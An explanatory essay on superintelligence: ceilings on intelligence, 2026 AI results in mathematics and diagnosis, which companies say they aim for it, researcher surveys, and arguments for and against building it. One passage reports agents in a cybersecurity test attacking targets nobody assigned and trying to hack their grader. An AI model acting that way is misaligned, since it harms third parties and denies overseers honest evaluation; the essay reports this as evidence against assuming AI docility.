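Copying gives machines a clearer advantage. Training a specialist doctor takes more than ten years, and each new doctor has to start from the beginning. A trained model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits in a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in under 15 minutes.

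More speed and more copies do not guarantee better thinking. But the human brain evolved under tight limits, so it is probably not the best possible design. It is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans do algebra. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the brain and how much from thousands of years of accumulated culture.

### Where machines already exceed people

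Machines have already passed the human level in parts of intellectual work. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, according to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. If this is true, mathematicians have the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

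In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a complete proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after volunteers had confirmed that it proves the right statement and run it through several independent checkers.

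On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work of training a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and many researchers believed that the best possible method would need little more than n². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the result, which is that the true exponent is 9/4. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an explicit version. If n is 10,000, the number of steps falls from a trillion to about a billion, ignoring constant factors, which may be large enough to cancel the saving in practice.

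AI systems have also done well in medicine, which has no proof checker. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes the company's study in *Science*, which compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

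These results show that human ability is not the ceiling in mathematics or diagnosis, but they are weaker evidence of general superiority. The physicians were generalists, so the study does not show that the system would beat the best specialist in each disease. Simulated patients also can't be frightened or leave out something embarrassing, as real ones can. As for the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge is himself an accomplished number theorist. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is correct, humans could solve the problem without AI.

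Williams also considers the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Klainerman thinks that proving theorems is not the main part of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that changed the whole of algebra. Klainerman doubts that a system trained to optimise a given objective could make a discovery like Galois's.

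The new proof could test that view. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two existing fields. If mathematicians find such an idea in the proof's 17 million lines, Klainerman's distinction will be much harder to defend, unless the idea was Alpöge's. If they find only a vast extension of known methods, the proof will be a good example in Klainerman's favor. So far it is too long and rough for anyone to tell.

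### Ceilings on intelligence

Ord lists several levels at which an improving AI's intelligence might stop rising. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it would lose games that are unfair enough. For example, a perfect chess player with only a king will lose to any competent opponent who has two queens.

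The available matter and energy set a tighter limit on intelligence. Our solar system has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion, and spreading to others would be slow. But this limit looks far above the human level. Under a physical principle called Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power nearly 10²² erasures a second. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Even if each operation needed a thousand erasures, an ideal computer could perform several thousand times as many on the same power.

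An AI might stop improving far below the limits set by physics. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of those limits, and the best possible neural network may use its chips poorly. Training data may run out in fields where people rarely write down what they know. Klainerman notes that published mathematics contains the finished ideas but not the thinking that led to them. The first AI to improve itself could also have a flaw that it never manages to remove. Ord therefore criticises the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to omniscience. Different AIs might also stop at different levels.

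### What more intelligence can achieve

A mind could also be far more intelligent than ours yet perform only slightly better on some tasks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to a factory's output. These returns depend on what else the task requires.

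Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop: two years of thinking, and eight of growing cells and waiting to see how patients fare. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would shorten the project to just over eight years. A cleverer mind might do better by designing a shorter trial or choosing a drug less likely to fail. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many such obstacles over time, though not physical laws. But some waiting may be unavoidable, for example to find out whether a treatment prevents dementia twenty years later.

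Computation also has limits. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ round trips through 60 cities, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no computer could check them all. Clever algorithms avoid most of the checking, and researchers have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points. However, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Other limits have been proved. OpenAI's proof rules out any matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4, however intelligent its inventor. As Klainerman points out, Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable.

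In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even a large gain in accuracy buys little extra foresight. Weather is the standard example. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Making the initial picture of the atmosphere more accurate then extends the useful forecast by

extra days = 2 × log₂(factor by which the initial error shrinks)

| Initial error shrinks by a factor of | Extra days of forecast |
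|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 |

Measuring the atmosphere's initial state a million times more accurately would extend weather forecasts by less than six weeks. Even that is an overestimate, because small disturbances, such as a single thundercloud, double in hours instead of days. For this reason, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that even near-perfect initial measurements would allow only a few weeks of useful forecasting. A superintelligence could get more out of existing measurements, but beyond some point it would need more instruments in the air and the sea. It might do more good by breeding a wheat that survives both drought and flood, since farmers would then depend less on forecasts.

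## Who says superintelligence is the goal

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and several younger companies have said they intend to build superintelligence, though they mean quite different things by it. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers have other priorities.

### Early ambitions

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, who named the field in 1955, wanted machines to do what people can do. They proposed a summer workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their list of seven topics included self-improvement, because they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably try to improve itself. But they did not propose to build a machine more intelligent than a person.

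Good went further in 1965, claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. This was a personal opinion rather than a research programme, and few academics repeated it in the following decades. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, suggests why in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and other computer scientists often viewed it with scepticism. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many who worked on machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Bostrom took over the speculation.

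Shane Legg was an exception. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, developed the Legg–Hutter score and ended by discussing how much power a superintelligent machine might have and why people should prepare for one. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company described its mission as solving intelligence, which does not specify how far beyond the human level the founders hoped to go.

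### OpenAI's move from AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI did not initially state superintelligence as its aim. When its founders announced it in December 2015, they wrote of advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity and of the good that human-level AI might do. The company's 2018 charter put AGI at the centre of its mission, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* quotes this definition.

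In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote about what might come after AGI in *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They mainly proposed ways to oversee such systems, but they also explained why OpenAI was building the technology, and they evidently thought their company might create superintelligence. That July, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control it and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

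In a January 2025 post quoted by TIME, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". A month earlier, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", and that a long continuation would lead from there to superintelligence. The two remarks are consistent, since AGI makes a poor final goal if it is close and changes little.

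The post also fed expectations that Altman then had to lower. Two weeks later, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and he publicly dismissed them as hype, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). But he kept superintelligence as the aim. In June he described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. In December he wrote in *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025) that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another ten years. The essay ends with the official mission, which is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

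On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable.

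If its leaders mean what they wrote, OpenAI no longer aims simply to build the most intelligent machine it can. But there is no agreed scale of intelligence, so developers would probably have to set limits on particular abilities, such as hacking or AI research.

### Companies founded or reorganised for the purpose

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. The founders planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to sell nothing along the way that might distract them.

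Meta, already an enormous business, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new division. A month later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence, perhaps in a pair of glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He wrote that others in the industry would rather direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

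Zuckerberg's letter does not specify how capable a personal superintelligence would be. It would help people reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends, and an assistant could do much of that without outdoing the best mathematicians. Goldman (2025) called the pitch underwhelming in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, noting how modest the examples were compared with the sums involved. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief came closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence by describing systems that surpass the best humans in science, problem-solving and technology, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

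Microsoft took up superintelligence late because, as Fortune (2025) reported, its deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train. After the companies renegotiated the deal, Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, and other senior researchers shifted their work to superintelligence, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

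Microsoft's goal may not be superintelligence even by Suleyman's own definition. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. But Suleyman describes "humanist superintelligence" as tending towards "the domain specific", with limits on its autonomy, and writes that Microsoft is not designing it to beat all humans at all tasks. His main example is MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system that outperformed physicians on difficult cases. A set of such systems, each superhuman in one field, would be more like AlphaFold than like the machines Good and Bostrom had in mind. However, Suleyman also promises an AI companion that helps people learn, work and cope with daily life, which would need much broader abilities.

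Suleyman presents the narrower aim as a safety measure. He writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission" in an interview with Albergotti (2025), *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. If Microsoft keeps to these limits, its superintelligence team will deliberately avoid building what most researchers call superintelligence.

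The word has also spread beyond the largest American companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that self-improving ASI was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years to computing and AI infrastructure. Two start-ups with the same goal became publicly known in 2026. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, and Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence.

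### Developers that prefer other words

Anthropic's leaders usually avoid the word "superintelligence" when they describe what the company is building. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also rejected "AGI" as imprecise and too associated with science fiction and hype, and used "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at ten times human speed or more.

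A system like that would come close to many definitions of superintelligence, even the demanding one from Google DeepMind's researchers. Their standard for comparison is large groups of experts, and so many fast copies could do far more work than such groups. Anthropic uses more cautious language than OpenAI, but its ambitions for the technology are not obviously smaller.

Google DeepMind mostly speaks of AGI. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI's *New Survey* listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose stated goal was to build AGI. Some DeepMind researchers have since written a paper on the path from AGI to ASI, but studying what might follow AGI does not commit the company to building ASI. Legg, who put superintelligence in the title of his thesis, is still one of the company's leading scientists.

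### The US government's use of the term

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would now call AI "super intelligence" in its documents. He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake and called the new name "much more accurate", according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). He also rejected global control of the technology and said "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

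Trump's rebrand applies to all AI, so a spam filter would count as super intelligence. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objects that the term already means something else. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence in the same month, and a reader used to the new official vocabulary might think they wanted to ban all AI.

The speech shows that the US government wants to lead in AI, but not that it has decided to build machines far more intelligent than people. Strategists who advise governments have, however, begun to plan for such machines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper from the research organisation RAND on how the United States could secure an advantage "on an uncertain path to superintelligence". RAND treats superintelligence as a transition the country has to survive rather than a goal. It recommends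 keeping options open, for example by investing in AI safety and in ways to verify international agreements, because nobody knows how the next phase will go.

### Whether the stated aim is a real one

Some critics think talk of superintelligence is mostly marketing. According to the AAAI panel, some researchers who study AI's present harms worry that companies cynically emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work look more significant and to distract people from the damage the companies already do. The panel doubts that a company gains from saying its product could end humanity, but adds that people who believe the technology is inevitable may not respond to it effectively.

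OpenAI's call for limits in November 2026 met similar suspicion. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the call to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, because a delay costs money, though six weeks is a short time.

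OpenAI and Microsoft also seem to treat AGI as more than a slogan, since they have negotiated contract terms about it. They reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. Windows Central's *Microsoft's vision for Humanist superintelligence* explains that under the revised 2025 deal, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that come after AGI.

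Lawyers on both sides evidently thought AGI might arrive soon enough to matter. But the profit test would be a strange way to recognise it, because a company could earn $100 billion from an excellent office assistant that had never made a discovery, and nothing from a brilliant system it kept in the laboratory. These clauses also set no test for superintelligence.

Company statements about superintelligence also lack precise targets. Altman gave a date, about 2035, but did not describe what OpenAI must have built by then. Zuckerberg wrote only that the rest of this decade would probably be decisive. Suleyman expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years and described it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, with strong planning and prediction in hospitals. His target is the most concrete of the three, but expert-level performance is a low bar for superintelligence.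 Without agreed tests, a company could claim success at almost any time, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong.

Heavy spending on AI is weak evidence that a company is aiming for superintelligence. Meta and Alibaba have put tens of billions of dollars into data centres and staff, but the same machines can rank advertisements, run chatbots and rent out computing power. A company that expected AI to stop at the human level might well spend as much. Investment in Safe Superintelligence is better evidence because the company planned to have no product other than superintelligence. Its investors have little reason to invest unless they think it might build something extraordinary or expect to sell their shares for more later.

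The history also suggests that the aim is not only marketing. Good and Legg wrote about superintelligence when they had nothing to sell, and Legg then helped found a leading AI company. Still, a sincere aim can help companies recruit. Suleyman's essay and the Safe Superintelligence website both end by inviting talented researchers to apply, and people who could work anywhere may prefer an ambitious project to making small improvements to an office assistant.

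The marketing objection is therefore more convincing about the word "superintelligence" than about the companies' work. All of them are plainly trying to build more capable AI, and some of their founders have wanted for many years to go far beyond the human level. But the word adds little information when Microsoft uses it for specialised tools or Meta uses it for a helpful companion.

### What AI researchers want

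Company leaders do not speak for the whole field. The survey that accompanied the AAAI panel's report comes closest to asking researchers about the field's aim. Of the 475 participants, 53 per cent were in North America and 67 per cent worked mainly in academia, according to The Decoder. Another 19 per cent came from companies, as van der Weij notes.

The survey made respondents choose between two priorities. Seventy-seven per cent preferred designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly, according to figures quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). But someone who wants AGI only if it is safe enough could reasonably pick either option, and hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, so the 77 per cent are not all opponents of AGI. Seventy per cent of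 respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people have a way to control AGI fully.

The sample also has weaknesses. Participants could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and only 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body, for example. The AGI figures may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

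A much larger survey, from University College London, asked about the pace of AI development rather than its purpose. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the survey's early results that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed, perhaps because they are more enthusiastic about AI in general or because they see little point in delaying what they expect to happen anyway.

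O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of those who answered named a threat to human existence. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, and 5 per cent named hype. The team infers that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, not as a potential superintelligence. But respondents were asked for only their main worry, and a researcher who expects superintelligence within decades could still worry more about fraud this year. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, which would include some fears about very capable machines.

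Other surveys mostly took the aim for granted or left it out. The Centre for the Governance of AI gave experts 50 statements about what companies that aim to build AGI should do, so its survey doesn't show whether experts supported that aim. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers focused on forecasts, such as when AI would reach certain milestones and how likely it was to cause human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this approach for treating researchers as having special access to the future. They prefer a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which found that 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

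None of these surveys asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, so they don't show how many researchers share the companies' aim. They are also old by the standards of the field. In the AAAI survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, more than a year before AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and determined the exponent of matrix multiplication. Some respondents may have since changed their minds about what AI can do and whether to develop it further.

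## The reasons given for building superintelligence, and the objections

People who favour building superintelligence give five main reasons: it would make every later invention for us, it would bring abundance, somebody will build it anyway, careful developers should build it before careless ones do, and machine successors would be good in themselves. These reasons are not all compatible. For example, someone who hopes that machines will replace people has little reason to insist that people stay in control.

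### The last invention

Good's argument from 1965 runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. Inventing is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine would be "docile enough" for people to control.
4. So once people have built it, they need never invent anything else.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine will be docile, and Good's version of that assumption is circular. He wanted the machine to tell people how to keep it under control, but people who cannot check its advice can safely follow it only if the machine is already docile.

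Vinge thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. An optimist could reply that rabbits did not design people, whereas developers choose what a model learns from and can discard versions that misbehave. But Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary business, where a bookkeeping agent that steals is worse than a slower one that doesn't, but it is more convincing about war.

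Recent experience gives little reason to assume that a superintelligent machine would be docile. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little economic damage and were far from superintelligent. But if developers cannot make today's agents reliably docile, they have no good reason to assume they could do so with a machine more intelligent than themselves.

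Docility might not be enough either. In a passage that Faisal quotes, Altman and Brockman warned in November 2026 that even a "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. If such a machine redesigned a country's power grid, engineers who could not follow the design could accept or reject it but hardly supervise it.

### Abundance

The argument from abundance is the one company leaders make most warmly:

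1. Science is the main source of improvements in human welfare.
2. A shortage of intelligence is the main limit on science.
3. Superintelligence would end that shortage.
4. So superintelligence would greatly improve human welfare.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls scientific progress the biggest driver of overall progress and describes intelligence and energy as the "fundamental limiters" on it. Amodei has personal reasons for a similar view. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If he is right, and the cures would save even one in ten of them, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths.

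The argument assumes that science mainly lacks intelligence, which is doubtful. Experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researcher is, and Altman has acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology. People also often don't benefit from what is already known. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly because patients lack money, clinics or a steady supply of drugs. Altman allows for this when he adds "good governance", in brackets, to the things we would need.

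A supporter can reply that superintelligence would make diagnosis and drugs much cheaper, which would help with tuberculosis too, and that good government can't cure Alzheimer's disease with what doctors know now. This reply is fair, but it supports only the claim that more intelligence would do a lot of good. It doesn't show that the good requires superintelligence, since narrow tools such as AlphaFold can provide some of it.

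### Inevitability

Vinge gave the classic version of the claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage.
2. Nobody will give up such an advantage if a rival might take it.
3. So if superintelligence is possible, somebody will build it, whatever governments want.

He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world were "in deadly fear" of the result, and that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders similarly justified their work on superintelligence partly by saying that its development would be almost impossible to stop.

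The history of other technologies is a reasonable test of this, and the results are mixed:

| Technology | Restraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries ended nearly all production |
| Cloning people | National bans, mostly since the late 1990s | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nine countries have them; in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s |
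| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |

Competition does not always prevent restraint, but restraint was mostly easier in the successful cases than it would be with AI. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and a cloned baby gives no country an advantage over its neighbours. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they give an enormous advantage. Restraint slowed their spread, but the great powers did not disarm.

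Inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that nuclear bombs require, which helped limit their spread. They could also find the large data centres full of specialised chips used to train leading AI models, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given ability requires. The Soviet programme shows that a state can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. There is also less room for failure with superintelligence. If a single uncontrolled system would be a catastrophe, a treaty that limited the number of owners to nine would not be enough.

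Vinge's claim is therefore false as a general law but could still be true of AI. Many people in the industry describe the same pressure without treating it as irresistible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Legg and Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask for a slowdown.

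Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it doesn't follow that any particular person should help build it. Vinge did not draw that conclusion. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that people would start, and thought they were free to influence how it began.

### Better us than others

To get from inevitability to a reason for building, one needs to add that it matters who does it:

1. Several companies or countries will be able to build superintelligence, even if some hold back.
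2. The danger depends heavily on how they build it.
3. A careful developer at the frontier reduces the danger more than it adds to it by speeding up the race.
4. So careful developers should build it, and lead if they can.

Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic on roughly this theory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he thinks a careful company improves the others, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei denies that he means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he argues that way about countries, writing that authoritarian states must not get there first.

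The argument depends most on the third premise, which Amodei concedes involves "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but it also makes them hurry. There is some reason to worry, because former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, with safety as a main reason, and each departure added a competitor as well as safety research. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether the company has made the race safer on balance.

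Any developer can also believe it is the careful one. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei cannot reconcile his moral concerns with his self-interest. He points out that Amodei's worries led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei wants outside evaluators placed inside AI companies and has compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because governments can impose serious penalties.

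Amodei partly agrees with Karpf's objection. He now proposes laws that would require every leading company to test its models and would let the government block dangerous ones. This addresses much of the objection, but it also weakens the original argument, because it matters much less whether a careful developer is ahead if the law can make all developers careful.

### Machine successors

A few people think that machines should eventually take over from humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. One way to set out the view is this:

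1. What matters is that minds flourish, whatever they are made of.
2. Superintelligent machines could have far better lives than people have.
3. So a future that belongs to such machines could be better than one that belongs to us.

The second premise is the hardest to defend. Most definitions of superintelligence concern only what a machine can do, so a machine could meet them and feel nothing. If such machines filled the galaxy, they would produce brilliant work, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Defenders can answer that a detailed enough copy of a human brain would probably feel what a human feels. That may be true, but companies are not building copies of brains, and a mistake here might be impossible to reverse.

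The argument also supports less than its defenders may want. If flourishing minds are good, that is a reason to add more, but not to remove existing ones. Children can usually do well while their parents are still alive, and new minds might not need to replace existing ones either.

Vinge guessed that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolved through violent competition. But his greatest hope was that people would become their own successors by enhancing themselves. Even that prospect troubled him. A mind that lives for thousands of years has to keep growing or it will repeat itself, and he asked what "fellow-feeling" it could still have with the person it once was.

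### Objections to the aim itself

Some critics object to having a single grand goal at all. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. People who use the term appear to agree when they don't. Vague goals also lead to weak experiments, because almost any result can count as progress.

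The group coined the phrase "generality debt" to describe how developers who promise a system that can do anything put off deciding what it is for and who should benefit. These decisions become harder later, much as a hasty fix to a program makes the next fix harder. The critics also think the enormous cost of computing leaves the choice of goals to a few companies, while nurses, farmers and most scientists have no say.

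They recommend pursuing many specific goals and having a wider group of people choose them. They admit they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. But they think people attach so many hopes and fears to the term that it would keep encouraging hype, however carefully researchers defined it.

These objections apply at least as strongly to "superintelligence", which has even less agreed meaning. But in 2026, general-purpose models from companies with vague goals produced rigorous mathematical proofs, which counts against the objection that vague goals lead to bad science. The proofs don't resolve the complaint about who chooses the goals, and they don't show that spending the same money on specific problems would have achieved less.

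In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the habit of ranking people by intelligence has survived, and that building AGI harms people with little power. They also object that AGI can't be tested as engineers normally test a product, under the conditions in which people will use it, because it is supposed to work everywhere.

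The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were leading eugenicists who also developed much of the statistics that doctors now use to test drugs, but that is not a reason to reject a drug trial. The same goes for predictions about what machines will be able to do. The history is more relevant to judgements of value, such as the belief that more intelligent beings have a better claim to the future, because no experiment could check them independently.

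Others see belief in the singularity as a substitute for religion. The science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in 2008, and borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the novelist Ken MacLeod. Kurzweil's forecast does resemble a religious one, since he expects a transforming event in about 2045, after which people might escape death. He replies that his forecasts come from data on the growth of computing, whose accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone hopes for.

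The comparison with religion suggests a test. If forecasters were mostly hoping to be saved, they might tend to predict that the singularity would arrive just within their own lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and did not find it.

In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for "Singularitarians" and wanted to hasten the singularity, but within months he began to worry that high intelligence would not make a machine kind. He now campaigns against building superintelligence. This could show that argument can change a believer's mind, or only that he replaced one quasi-religious belief with another, in which superintelligence brings doom instead of salvation.

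### Tools, predictors and enhanced people

Critics of building superintelligence usually still want some kinds of AI. The simplest alternative is a collection of narrow tools, each excellent at one job, which is close to Microsoft's stated goal. Narrow tools are easier to test, and a program that only predicts protein shapes cannot take over a power station. But somebody has to choose each problem and build a tool for it, so narrow tools are least useful where nobody knows what to look for.

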